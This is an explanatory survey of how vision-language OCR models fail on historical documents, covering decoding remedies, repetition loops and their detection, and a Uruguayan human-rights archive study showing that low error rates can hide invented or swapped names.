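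Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the version known as VCD to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a picture. In one of their examples, a model looks at a black banana, and the more noise they add to the picture, the more it favours "yellow". With ℓ for the scores,

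$$\ell_{\text{VCD}} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{clean}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose "times" scores 5.0 on both the clean and the noisy image, while "tides" scores 4.5 on the clean image and 1.0 on the noisy one. Ordinary decoding produces "times". With α = 1, the value used in the Inria study, "times" stays at 5.0 and "tides" rises to 2 × 4.5 − 1.0 = 8.0, so the model writes "tides", the printed word.

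VCD only considers tokens that have at least a tenth of the leading token's probability on the clean image. This keeps out absurd candidates, but it also limits VCD to changing fairly close decisions. If a model gives "problem" 1,000 times the probability of the first fragment of "prbolem", VCD never considers the printed spelling.

M3ID, from Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, leaves out the image instead of adding noise. They had found that the image influences a caption less and less as the caption grows, so their correction gets stronger with each token. In the Inria version,

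$$\ell_{\text{M3ID}} = (1+w_t)\,\ell_{\text{image}} - w_t\,\ell_{\text{text}}, \qquad w_t = \min(0.5,\ e^{0.02t}-1)$$

The weight starts near zero and reaches its limit of 0.5 after about 20 tokens.

The next table shows how each remedy changed the median CER of the two Qwen models, in points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model and language | Script mask | VCD | M3ID | Text-only correction |
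|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Greek | +74.7 | +0.25 | −1.06 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Greek | +62.1 | +0.13 | −1.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Arabic | +0.09 | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Arabic | +0.11 | −0.50 | +2.91 | +2.38 |

M3ID helped in Greek but made results worse in Arabic, where VCD helped. VCD made no reliable difference in Greek. With the 2-billion-parameter model, VCD improved 1,706 Arabic lines but worsened 955. Neither method improved olmOCR-2 in Greek, although its low gain on wrong words had made it look like the best candidate.

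Nobody has established why the effects reverse, but the length of the text may partly explain it. In Greek the models worked through whole pages, and the image made a typical correct token only 1.6 to 3 times as probable. In Arabic they had one line of about ten words, with little earlier text to predict from, and the factor was roughly 50 to 80. A method that strengthens the image's influence may help when a model relies on the text it has already written, but may only distort good decisions when the model already depends heavily on the image. Favero and colleagues guarded against this by switching the correction off whenever the model was confident, while the formula in the Inria study limits the correction's weight. This explanation fits M3ID but not VCD, which applies a stronger correction from the first token and still improved the Arabic lines.

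M3ID's gains in Greek may also be exaggerated, because the researchers measured them against a weakened baseline. They ran both M3ID and the baseline under a rule that no sequence of three tokens may occur twice. If a Greek word takes three tokens, the model can write it only once per page. This is a serious handicap when transcribing a page but hardly matters on a ten-word line.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) doubt that contrastive decoding works as its inventors describe. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, they traced its success on questions about objects to two side effects. The method pushes models towards answering "yes", and its filter on unlikely tokens makes random sampling behave almost like always taking the top token. Neither effect can explain the Arabic gains, because a transcript contains no yes-or-no answers and the Inria baseline already took the top token every time.

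A stronger objection comes from *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether VCD's correction was different when the model was hallucinating. The correction separated hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.523, about the same as chance. In image captions, random noise of the same size worked at least as well as the correction. Nobody has run that control on transcripts, so VCD may have improved the Arabic lines without removing any of the prior.

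### Dropping transcripts that are too long

Length-based abstention is meant to catch loops. The researchers discarded transcripts that were too much longer than the reference, but this didn't improve any system's median in either language. The median was the wrong measure for this remedy because loops that affect 1% of lines barely change it. The rule also depends on the length of the correct text, which an archive that needs a transcript wouldn't have. A usable version would have to estimate the length from the image, for example by counting lines.

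### Correcting the text without the page

The last remedy is to have a language model correct the finished transcript. Karamolegkou and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B for this, giving it three examples but no image. The model can therefore correct an error only by judging what the original text probably was, and relying on such judgments also causes rewriting.

In Greek, correction improved four of the seven systems, Tesseract the most, by 0.90 points. In Arabic, it made six of the seven worse. It raised Kraken's CER by 4.5 points from 3.1%, improving 185 lines and worsening 2,298.

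A corrector needs context, an input with mistakes worth fixing, and a good knowledge of the language. Each Arabic line gave it about ten words of context, while a Greek page gives it hundreds. Kraken's Arabic was also already accurate, so most changes could only add errors. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, found the same effect of input quality in English, French and German. The best system for each test set cut the error rate from 5.5% to 0.8% on the noisiest German books, but only from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest.

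The winning team, from the French national library and the company Mistral AI, had further trained its model on about 80 billion tokens of historical documents. Its automatic checker still flagged 42% of the corrections as suspicious on the first attempt, and 6% after the system tried again. Another team prompted Qwen3-8B without extra training, and its error rate in French was slightly higher than that of the uncorrected text. Because the organisers wanted searchable text, the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation and the reference texts replaced some old letter forms, which made the competition less strict than a test of faithful copying.

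The language makes a difference even when the method stays the same. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) found that correction helped with English but not to a useful degree with Finnish. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), correction worsened the output of every pipeline on historical Spanish texts, partly because the model added comments.

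Giving the corrector the image as well would let it check its guesses. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR* (2026) describes a system that receives both the page and Tesseract's draft. The draft can help the VLM keep to words that are on the page, but it can also lead the VLM to repeat Tesseract's habitual mistakes.

### Training on the script

Unlike these remedies, the fine-tuning by Angleraud and colleagues taught models to read the letters better. They trained VLMs on synthetic pages, real scans or both. Their best model, a Qwen3-VL-8B, reached a median CER of 1.0% on real Greek scans, compared with 5.1% for the version without fine-tuning in the Inria comparison and 4.1% for Kraken. The 300 real training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, so the result may not carry over to other editions.

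*HisDoc-OCR*, a system for historical Chinese documents, gives more weight in training to each character's first occurrence on a page, to make the model rely more on the image. The model has to read a first occurrence from the image, whereas it can often predict a repeated character from the text it has already written. Nobody has yet run the scrambled-letter test on the fine-tuned Greek model. That test would show whether the model reads the letters better or has mainly learned more Greek.

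## Blank pages and repetition loops in scanned library books

All five VLMs in the Inria comparison fell into repetition loops on some Arabic lines. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* shows that loops are also common on printed books in European languages. FineBooks, a collaboration between the company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, uses the leaderboard to test whether open OCR models can transcribe historical books at scale. The test set has 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes in English, German, French and Latin. Experts transcribed these pages by hand for an earlier European digitisation programme.

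*Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) reports that 19 of the 26 models in the November 2026 edition got stuck in a loop on at least one page, and the worst did so on more than 6% of pages. One of the pages is a blank leaf from an 1881 volume of a Russian entomology journal. OvisOCR2, a 0.8-billion-parameter vision-language model specialised for OCR, transcribed it as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." It wrote this sentence 1,490 times, reaching its limit of 16,384 tokens partway through the last copy.

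A blank page has no CER, because the reference has no characters to divide by. The leaderboard instead divides the total errors on all pages by the total number of reference characters. If the 2,165 pages averaged 1,500 characters each (an invented figure), the 68,519 characters that OvisOCR2 wrote for the blank leaf would add 2.1 percentage points to its overall CER. The leaderboard therefore also lists error rates for near-empty pages and the share of pages with loops. Some models that read full pages well do very badly on near-empty ones.

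### The same sentence from four models

Three other models on the leaderboard also wrote the sentence about the fox for a blank page, but they wrote it once and stopped. The sentence contains every letter of the alphabet, so people use it to display typefaces and test keyboards, and the models have probably seen it in many training images. With no letters to read, a model can rely only on its language prior, which may favour a sentence that often appears alone on a page.

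Faulty training data could have the same effect. If a program that renders synthetic pages sometimes fails to draw the text but keeps the label, the model learns to output this sentence for a blank image. The four models may also share training data or a parent model. Nobody has tested any of these explanations, but the image-gain method would help to separate them. If the sentence is just as likely with no image as with a blank page, it comes from the prior, whereas if the blank page makes it more likely, the model has learned to connect the two.

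The obvious remedy is to train on blank pages with empty transcripts. In *Typhoon OCR 2*, a report on two small models for Thai, English and Chinese documents, Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026) included some blank pages in their training data but did not measure their effect.

### Why a loop keeps going

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop as positive feedback, in which each copy of a phrase makes another copy more probable. After each sentence about the fox, OvisOCR2 either selects the end marker or starts the sentence again. In an invented example, another copy has a probability of 0.4 after the first sentence and the end marker has 0.6. A decoder that always takes the most probable token stops there, as the three other models did. If another copy has a probability of 0.6 instead, the decoder writes it. Two copies may then raise the probability of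 a third to 0.9, and three may raise that of a fourth to 0.99. The end marker never becomes the most probable token, so the output stops only at the length limit. A small difference between two models after the first sentence can therefore lead one to make a one-line error and the other a 16,384-token error.

Drawing tokens at random gives the model a chance to escape. If every further copy has a probability *r*, the probability of 1,489 more copies in a row is

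$$r^{1489}$$

This is about 0.0000003 for *r* = 0.99, but 0.86 for *r* = 0.9999. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites studies in which the next token becomes almost certain once a loop has begun, and random sampling then does little to break the loop.

Nonesung and colleagues measured the effect of random sampling on 160 prompts. When one version of their model always took the most likely token, 13.1% of its outputs reached the 6,144-token limit. The share fell to 5.3% at a temperature of 0.8, which adds moderate randomness, and to 1.4% at a temperature of 1. But random sampling can also pick the wrong letter on a page the model would otherwise have copied correctly, so most OCR tests use the most likely token.

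### Training data or copying circuits

It is still unclear why networks learn this feedback. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reviews two explanations. The first is that networks learn it from their training data, in which a passage that has already occurred twice is often about to occur again. Researchers who trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by repetitiveness found that more repetitive training text produced more repetitive output.

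In the second account, the loops come from copying circuits, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy whatever followed it. *From Retrieval to Recognition* found that full-page transcription relies on many of the heads that copy ordinary text, so such heads would be hard to remove from an OCR model. The two accounts overlap, since repetition in the training data also affects whether copying circuits form.

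Vera Zúñiga compared 17 language models that other groups had already trained. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, given only the last two. Zúñiga counted how often each model got stuck repeating one token forever. The Pythia and GPT-Neo models learned from the same collection of text, and nearly all of them got stuck most often on the line-break token. Pythia models got stuck in 37% to 80% of the starts, but GPT-Neo models in at most 5%. A Pythia model trained on a version of the collection without near-duplicates got stuck about as often as the original (43% against 46%).

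So the data alone does not determine whether a model gets stuck, though the comparison does not show what else does. Similarly, all four models that wrote about the fox produced the same sentence, but only OvisOCR2 kept repeating it. The parallel is loose because Vera Zúñiga's models had no prompt and a context of only two tokens, whereas a model transcribing a page has a context of thousands. In a companion study, the effect disappeared in four of six models when the context was sixteen tokens.

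### What starts a loop on a page

Loops were already a known problem when *Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) presented a model from Meta that converts pages of scientific papers into marked-up text. The model has 350 million parameters and looped on 1.5% of its test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. In some loops, it alternated between two sentences, changing them slightly. In others, mainly in reference lists, it counted its own repetitions.

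Blecher and colleagues noticed that loops usually followed a mistake. On one page from an old textbook, Nougat wrote a comma instead of a full stop and then began to repeat itself. Training rarely prepares a model to continue from its own errors, so after making one, it can easily start copying its recent output.

Unfamiliar scripts make mistakes more likely, and Nougat, trained almost entirely on English, looped immediately on non-Latin scripts. But reading badly doesn't always lead to looping. In tests by Nonesung and colleagues, OvisOCR2 scored 79.9 out of 100 on English pages and 14.7 on Thai pages, but looped on 3 of the 320 pages. It looped nearly three times as often on the library books, which are in European languages, with loops on 55 of 2,165 pages.

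Some pages are repetitive. An index may contain long rows of dots between entries and page numbers, and a table may have dozens of empty cells. A faithful transcript of either looks like the beginning of a loop, and the model has to detect where the real repetition ends. Such pages could plausibly trigger loops, but van Strien's notes mention them only because their correct transcripts can be mistaken for loops.

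### Nougat's fix and the penalties that followed

Blecher and colleagues replaced a token in the correct text with a random one on a small share of Nougat's training pages, so that it would learn to continue correctly after an error. This reduced failed conversions of unfamiliar documents by 32% without reducing accuracy. *LOCR* (2024) added location guidance to help the decoder keep its place on the page. In tests on papers it had not seen in training, it still failed through repetition on 1.3% of pages from 1,000 quantum physics papers and 1.8% of pages from 1,000 marketing papers.

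A simpler idea is to lower the score of every token the model has already written. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that this repetition penalty reduced loops in several text models, but a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The penalty is even less suitable for transcription, because ordinary pages constantly repeat words and digits. When Nonesung and colleagues tried a mild penalty, the number of looping pages fell only from 64 to 56.

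In 2026, several developers turned to training that penalises whole outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning scores one token at a time against a correct transcript, so it never penalises loops the model generates itself. Reinforcement learning scores complete transcripts, so the reward can depend on how they end. In *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, a transcript receives no reward if it exceeds the task's length limit or ends in a short fragment repeated more than a set number of times.

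Nonesung and colleagues measured what a similar reward achieves. With *m* for the accuracy of the transcript and *k* for the number of kinds of structural fault in it, such as heavy repetition or a malformed table, their reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output reaches the limit without an end marker} \\ m \cdot \max(0.6,\ 1 - 0.1k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The limit was 6,144 tokens during training. Reinforcement learning can penalise loops only if they occur in the sampled transcripts. In earlier runs at a temperature of 1, loops were rare in the samples, and the finished model looped as often as before. The researchers therefore lowered the temperature to 0.8, at which some loops still occurred.

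If a training page needs 7,000 tokens, the rule gives no credit to a model that copies it faithfully but partial credit to one that stops after 5,000. A model trained on many such pages could learn to leave text out.

DharmaOCR, a pair of models for documents in Brazilian Portuguese, uses a different method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The model sees two transcripts of the same page, a preferred one *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one *y*<sub>ℓ</sub>, and training reduces

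$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_\ell \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\ell \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls when π gives the preferred transcript a higher probability than π<sub>ref</sub> does, or the rejected transcript a lower one. Cardoso and colleagues built 49,170 such pairs from the output of four models and the correct transcripts, and used transcripts with repetition loops as the rejected examples wherever they could.

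The next table shows how many outputs looped at each stage. Nonesung and colleagues tested on 320 pages and mostly averaged four runs. Cardoso and colleagues tested on 496 images.

| Model | Final stage | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon OCR 2 (2 billion parameters) | Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Typhoon OCR 2 (0.8 billion) | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 12.8 | 8.5 |
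| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | DPO | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | DPO | 7 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DPO | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | DPO | 168 | 80 | 20 |

The last stage reduced loops in all seven models. Supervised fine-tuning increased them in three, although it greatly improved the accuracy of all three. The counts are small, so chance could have affected these results considerably. DharmaOCR's best loop rate, 0.20% for the Nanonets model, represents a single image. Cardoso and colleagues also give two different figures for olmOCR-2.

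Stopping loops also improved accuracy in the larger Typhoon model. About 14 pages that had failed became readable, and they account for 84% of the reduction in text errors. Fewer than half of these pages had failed because of loops. Among the others was a page of a Thai textbook from which the earlier version had copied only the page number.

DPO can also damage other skills. It lowered the transcription score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 0.819 to 0.793, though the other four models changed little or improved. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a larger loss in a text model. Two rounds of DPO, with an extra fine-tuning stage before them, cut repetition and similar failures from 11.9% of outputs to 0.2%. DPO without the extra stage lowered the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 97.7% to 80.7%, and adding the stage raised it to 92.7%. The developers concluded that the two examples in a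 pair should differ only in the fault training is meant to remove.

### Loops in handwritten Urdu

All the models in the table are open. Cardoso and colleagues also tested commercial systems but gave no loop rates for them. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) tested open and commercial models on 2,465 single lines of handwriting. It counted an output as a loop if a phrase of up to four words occurred at least three times in a row. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped on 1.66% of the lines and Qwen3-VL-8B on 0.81%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never looped.

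The difference should not be attributed to commercial models as such. Yaqoob and colleagues ran the Qwen models compressed to 4 bits to fit them on a small graphics card, which may have made them worse, but also gave them a mild repetition penalty, which probably made them loop less. Gemini was also the most accurate in the test, with a CER of 17%, compared with 65% and 49% for the Qwen models, so it made fewer of the mistakes that can start a loop.

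The four groups also define a loop differently. Yaqoob and colleagues count three repeats in a row as a loop, while Cardoso and colleagues also require the output to reach the length limit. Loop rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

### Finding loops in saved text

Detecting a loop while the model is still generating text saves the most time. Nougat's developers did this by tracking the score of the top token at each step, which varies irregularly in normal text but repeats a pattern in a loop. They measured how much the scores varied within each stretch of 15 tokens, then how much that figure changed over the last 200 tokens. If it hardly changed, the program stopped the output. Cardoso and colleagues estimate that cutting looping outputs to the average length could, in some cases, let a server finish a batch of pages over 42% sooner.

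An archive often has only the finished text, without any scores. Van Strien tested three checks for this situation, none of which needs another AI model.

The first check is whether two or more pages in a batch share the highest token count. If they do, that count is probably the length limit, because every page that reaches the limit stops at the same number of tokens, while ordinary pages end at many different lengths. The check can't find the limit if fewer than two pages reach it, and it gives a false result if two normal pages happen to tie for longest.

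The second check counts the tokens in one transcript and compares the total with the limit, if the user knows it. Splitting saved text into tokens again doesn't always give the original count, so van Strien allowed a margin of eight tokens. The limit can be hard to find. The models' configuration files never contained the limit a run had used, and their documentation gave it for only 7 of 19 runs.

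The third check compresses the last 500 characters with zlib, a compression program that replaces repeated text with short references to its earlier occurrence. The end of the text about the fox shrank to 12% of its size. The check flags a transcript as a probable loop if it has at least 3,000 characters and its ending shrinks to less than 30% of its size. Van Strien compressed only the end because a loop can follow a long stretch of correct text, which would hide the loop if the whole transcript were compressed.

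| Check | Pages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared maximum, original token counts | 768 of 768 | 0 |
| Shared maximum, counts from saved text | 719 of 749 | 0 |
| Token count against the known limit | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| Compression of the ending | 736 of 749 | 51 in about 40,000 normal pages |
| Compression, second collection of documents | 392 of 412 | 75 |

The fourth row overstates how well the check works, because van Strien chose the thresholds using the same data he tested them on. When he left one model out while choosing the thresholds and then tested on it, the check found 99.6% of the loops but raised 143 false alarms. In the second collection, about one flagged page in six was a false alarm. He read 12 of these false alarms, and 11 were tables. In a correct transcript of a 1907 index of birds, dots and spaces made up 76% of the last 500 characters, so it looked like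 a loop.

The compression check misses loops that count upwards, such as "779. S / 780. E / 781. S", because the numbers keep changing. It also excludes outputs below a minimum length, so it would miss loops in the Urdu test, where outputs were limited to 128 tokens.

### Pages that are too long for the limit

The two token checks show only that the model reached its token limit, which can also happen on a page with a lot of text. This hardly mattered for the library books, because the limits were far above the length of a normal page. In a set of historical newspapers with a limit of 16,384 tokens, 190 pages reached the limit, and fewer than half of those contained loops. The rest were dense pages that the model had been copying normally.

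A cut-off page is harder to notice than a loop, because all the text in the transcript may be correct. If a newspaper page needs 20,000 tokens and the last 18% is cut off, a reader without the image may assume that the final article ends there. An archive can't use character error rate (CER) to find the gap unless it has a reference text.

The two checks work best together. If a transcript reaches the limit and its ending compresses well, it is probably a loop and needs a second attempt or another model. If it reaches the limit but its ending doesn't compress well, it was probably cut off and needs a higher limit. Loops that count upward and tables full of empty cells can still be misclassified.

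Deleting the repeated text doesn't always repair a looping page. If the loop began halfway down, the model never copied the lower half, but the cleaned transcript will look complete. A model can also stop too early without reaching any limit, like the one that copied only the page number from the Thai textbook. None of the three checks would flag that page.

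## A Uruguayan archive: low error rates with invented names

The Berrutti Archive holds more than 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports that Uruguayan government agencies produced during the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators use archives like this to reconstruct state violence and identify victims, so a wrong name in a transcript can do harm. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, published in July 2026, tested 17 open OCR systems on 175 of the pages, which Uruguay's national human rights institution had cleared for release.

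The scans are hard to read because every pixel is pure black or white, which makes specks of dirt look like ink and can erase faint strokes. For privacy reasons, the researchers used only systems they could run on their own machines, so the results don't cover the large commercial models.

Models that accept free-form instructions all received the same prompt. The instructions were to preserve the original spelling, accents, abbreviations, dates and numbers, not to correct or expand abbreviations, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" only where they could not read the page. Models with a built-in OCR prompt used that instead. The table shows a selection of the results.

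| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Gemma 4 | General | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR-specialised | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% |
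| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 22.42% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

The researchers conclude that VLMs consistently beat traditional OCR on both measures. The median WER supports this for every VLM tested, but docTR had a lower mean CER than 9 of the 14 VLM runs, including Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, which had the best median.

Qwen's mean CER is far above its median, which shows that most of its copies were very good and a minority were very bad. If half of the 175 pages have a CER of at most 1.72%, the rest must average at least 20.7% to bring the mean to 11.17%. The same calculation for docTR gives at least 14.8%.

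About 17 empty transcripts could explain the gap between Qwen's mean and median error rates, but so could a single repetition loop 17 times as long as its page. The mean is 10.1 points above the median for WER and 9.5 points above it for CER. Scattered misreadings would raise WER several times as much as CER, whereas a missing or added passage raises both by about the same amount. The gap therefore probably comes from missing or added passages, although a page copied in a different order from the reference would have a similar effect on both rates.

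### Four ways the copies went wrong

The researchers then compared transcripts with the pages and found four recurring failures. They give examples of each but no counts, so the study doesn't show how often these errors happen.

The most visible failure is missing text. Models skipped passages at the beginning, middle or end of a page, or copied correctly for a while and then got stuck in a loop. The loops often began at long rows of dots. These rows seem to trigger real loops here, whereas Van Strien's notes on the library books mention them only as a source of false alarms.

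Some models also corrected the spelling, despite the prompt. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode changed "avejas" to the standard "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" as typed. DocTR made no such corrections, though it misread some letters. Surya-OCR corrected less than the other VLMs, but it often replaced hard-to-read words with English ones. The researchers suggest that its prior leans towards English. This would explain the English substitutions and also the fewer corrections, since a model with a weak expectation of Spanish would be less likely to correct Spanish spelling.

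Other transcripts contained text that was nowhere on the page. Where damage had left nothing to read, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words instead of "[ilegible]". Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests the words came from the models and not from faint traces in the image. Models also added names to lists of names, even when the typing was clear. Lists may be especially risky because one name makes another likely, and nothing in the wording indicates where the list ends.

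Models also replaced the names of people and countries with other names. The replacement was usually of the same type, so the sentence stayed grammatical and the new name looked as natural as the old one. In most of the examples the scan was clearly legible. A careful reader who saw a blurred surname would know to check the image, but nothing in these transcripts suggests that a check is needed.

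### Why the error rate hides a changed name

Suppose a page has 2,000 characters, or about 330 Spanish words. A model copies it perfectly except that it replaces one eight-letter surname with another. Correcting the name takes at most eight edits, so the CER is at most 0.4%. If "González" becomes "Martínez", the last two letters match, so the CER is 0.3%. If "Gómez" becomes "López", the CER is 0.1%.

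Suppose a traditional recogniser gets every name right but drops 40 accents, writing "Martinez" for "Martínez" and "policia" for "policía". The CER is 2%, and the WER is about 12%, compared with 0.3% for the page with the wrong surname. Both measures rate the copy without accents as worse, but it is more useful to an archive because any Spanish reader can restore the accents, while finding the real González requires checking the image.

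Harmless errors of this kind are common in docTR's transcripts. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), members of the same team, inspected its output in a follow-up paper, *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, and found that many differences involved accented vowels and the letter ñ. This explains how docTR can have a CER below 6% and still get a quarter of the words on a typical page wrong.

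Invented entries also raise the error rate only slightly. Two extra 15-character names in a list add 30 edits, or 1.5%, which is still less than the missing accents add.

CER is still a good measure of how much typing a proofreader must do. It fails here because it weights every character equally, even though most characters in a sentence are predictable from the others and those in a name are not.

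### What OmniDocBench measures

Developers of new OCR models mostly report scores on two other tests, OmniDocBench and olmOCR-Bench. Version 1.6 of OmniDocBench has 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types, and *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its scoring. Text counts by normalised edit distance (NED), the number of edits divided by length, so 0 is a perfect copy. TEDS compares the structure and contents of tables, and CDM compares the symbols in formulas. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmarks, gives the overall score as

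$$\text{Overall} = \frac{100\,(1-\text{NED}) + \text{TEDS} + \text{CDM}}{3}$$

The top scores are now close together. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reported 96.33 in June, and OvisOCR2 reached 96.58 in July. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.83 for its own model and 96.87 for TeleOCR. In October, *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reported 96.74 for the successor to OvisOCR2, from the same Alibaba team. The highest score, 97.18, is for OXR, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. It comes from *RSI立大功！国产开源登顶全球第一，1.3B OXR重塑OCR* (2026), an enthusiastic article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), which doesn't say which version of the benchmark OXR was tested on.

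Wrong names would barely change this ranking. If a model replaced one eight-letter surname on every 2,000-character page, its text score would fall by at most 0.4 points. Text counts for a third of the total, so the overall score would fall by at most 0.13 points, less than half the 0.31-point gap between OXR and TeleOCR.

The benchmark penalizes missing passages in proportion to their length, but it penalizes loops less heavily. If the edit distance is divided by the length of the longer text, as is usual, even an endless loop can reduce the score by no more than that page's full value. OvisOCR2 looped on 55 of the 2,165 library pages in the FineBooks test. Looping at the same rate on OmniDocBench would lower the text score by at most 2.5 points and the total by at most 0.85, so a model can loop this often and still score above 96.

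Corrected spelling is hardest to detect, because a correction counts as an error only if the reference contains unusual spellings, as FaithC4's does. The Berrutti researchers point out that clean scans in modern, standardised language dominate the common benchmarks.

Developers do ask their models for faithful copies. OvisOCR3's prompt for plain transcription, which is also meant for scanned pages, forbids "translation, paraphrasing, correction, or completion" but produces text without markup. Its prompt for converting a whole document to Markdown forbids only translation and paraphrasing. An archive that wants headings and tables marked up would use the Markdown prompt, and the overall score cannot show whether the missing ban on correction matters.

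High scores also depend on clean images. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's score fell from 96.33 to 93.19 on Real5-OmniDocBench, which uses physical captures of the documents. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* lists its score as 87.36 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder variant. A black-and-white microfilm scan is likely to be harder still.

### What olmOCR-Bench checks

For olmOCR-Bench, the research institute Ai2 wrote more than 7,000 small tests for 1,402 documents. A model's score is the percentage of tests it passes, so OXR's 87.84 does not mean that it copied 88% of the characters correctly.

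A check may require that a certain sentence appear in the output, or that one passage come before another. Other checks cover neighbouring cells in a table, the rendering of a formula, or signs of a repetition loop. A wrong digit in a tested table cell fails its check even if thousands of other characters are correct.

The checks can miss errors because they cover only part of a page. If five checks each cover 100 characters of a 2,000-character page, a wrong surname in the other three quarters doesn't lower the score. Some checks also tolerate a few differing characters, so "abejas" can pass for "avejas". The checks can't catch invented names, because a test writer can list text that must not appear only if they can foresee it.

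Many of Ai2's "must not appear" checks are for page headers, footers and page numbers, which clutter text used to train language models. In an archive, the header may contain the file number or the name of the office that wrote the report. A model tuned for this benchmark learns to omit the header.

The next table compares how well these measures detect each failure from the Uruguayan pages. The last column covers searching the transcript for names that people have marked on the page, a method Mariño and colleagues used.

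| Failure | CER or OmniDocBench text score | olmOCR-Bench | Search for marked names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing passage | Detects it, in proportion to length | If a check covers the passage | If the passage contains names |
| Repetition loop | Detects it | Usually | If names are lost after the loop starts |
| Corrected spelling | One or two edits, if the reference keeps the misspelling | If an exact check covers the word | No |
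| Added name | A few edits | No | No |
| Swapped name or country | A few edits | If a check covers it | Yes, the real name is missing |

Automated training can miss the same kind of error. To improve OXR, its developers had a general-purpose VLM compare each transcript with the page and label it correct, wrong or uncertain, then generated new training material for the weak points. 量子位 presents this as safe because every document has one objectively correct transcript. That is true, but the VLM also has a language prior, so it may accept "abejas" for the same reason that the first model wrote it.

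### Searching for the names themselves

The October study by Mariño and colleagues measures what the benchmarks miss. People marked 5,209 names, dates, places, organisations and identifying numbers (for a person, document, law or file) on the same 175 pages, an average of 30 per page.

For each marked item, a program searches the transcript for the same string, allowing up to *k* character edits. The match must start and end at word boundaries, so "Paz" inside "capaz" doesn't count. If a name occurs three times on the page, the copy needs it three times. The share of items found is the coverage:

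$$\text{Cov@}k = \frac{\text{items found with at most } k \text{ edits}}{\text{all marked items}}$$

At *k* = 0, only exact copies count. The CER in the next table is the total number of errors on all pages divided by the total number of characters, so long pages weigh more than in the July averages.

| System | Pooled CER | All items found exactly | People | Dates | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
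| Qwen 3.6 | 9.78% | 85.4% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Chandra-OCR 2 | 14.62% | 73.1% | 59.0% | 84.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 14.08% | 68.0% | 59.1% | 78.7% | 57.9% |
| Surya-OCR | 8.15% | 67.2% | 53.3% | 73.5% | 68.1% |
| docTR | 10.82% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 13.85% | 57.9% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 21.8% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 10.73% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 42.9% | 63.1% |

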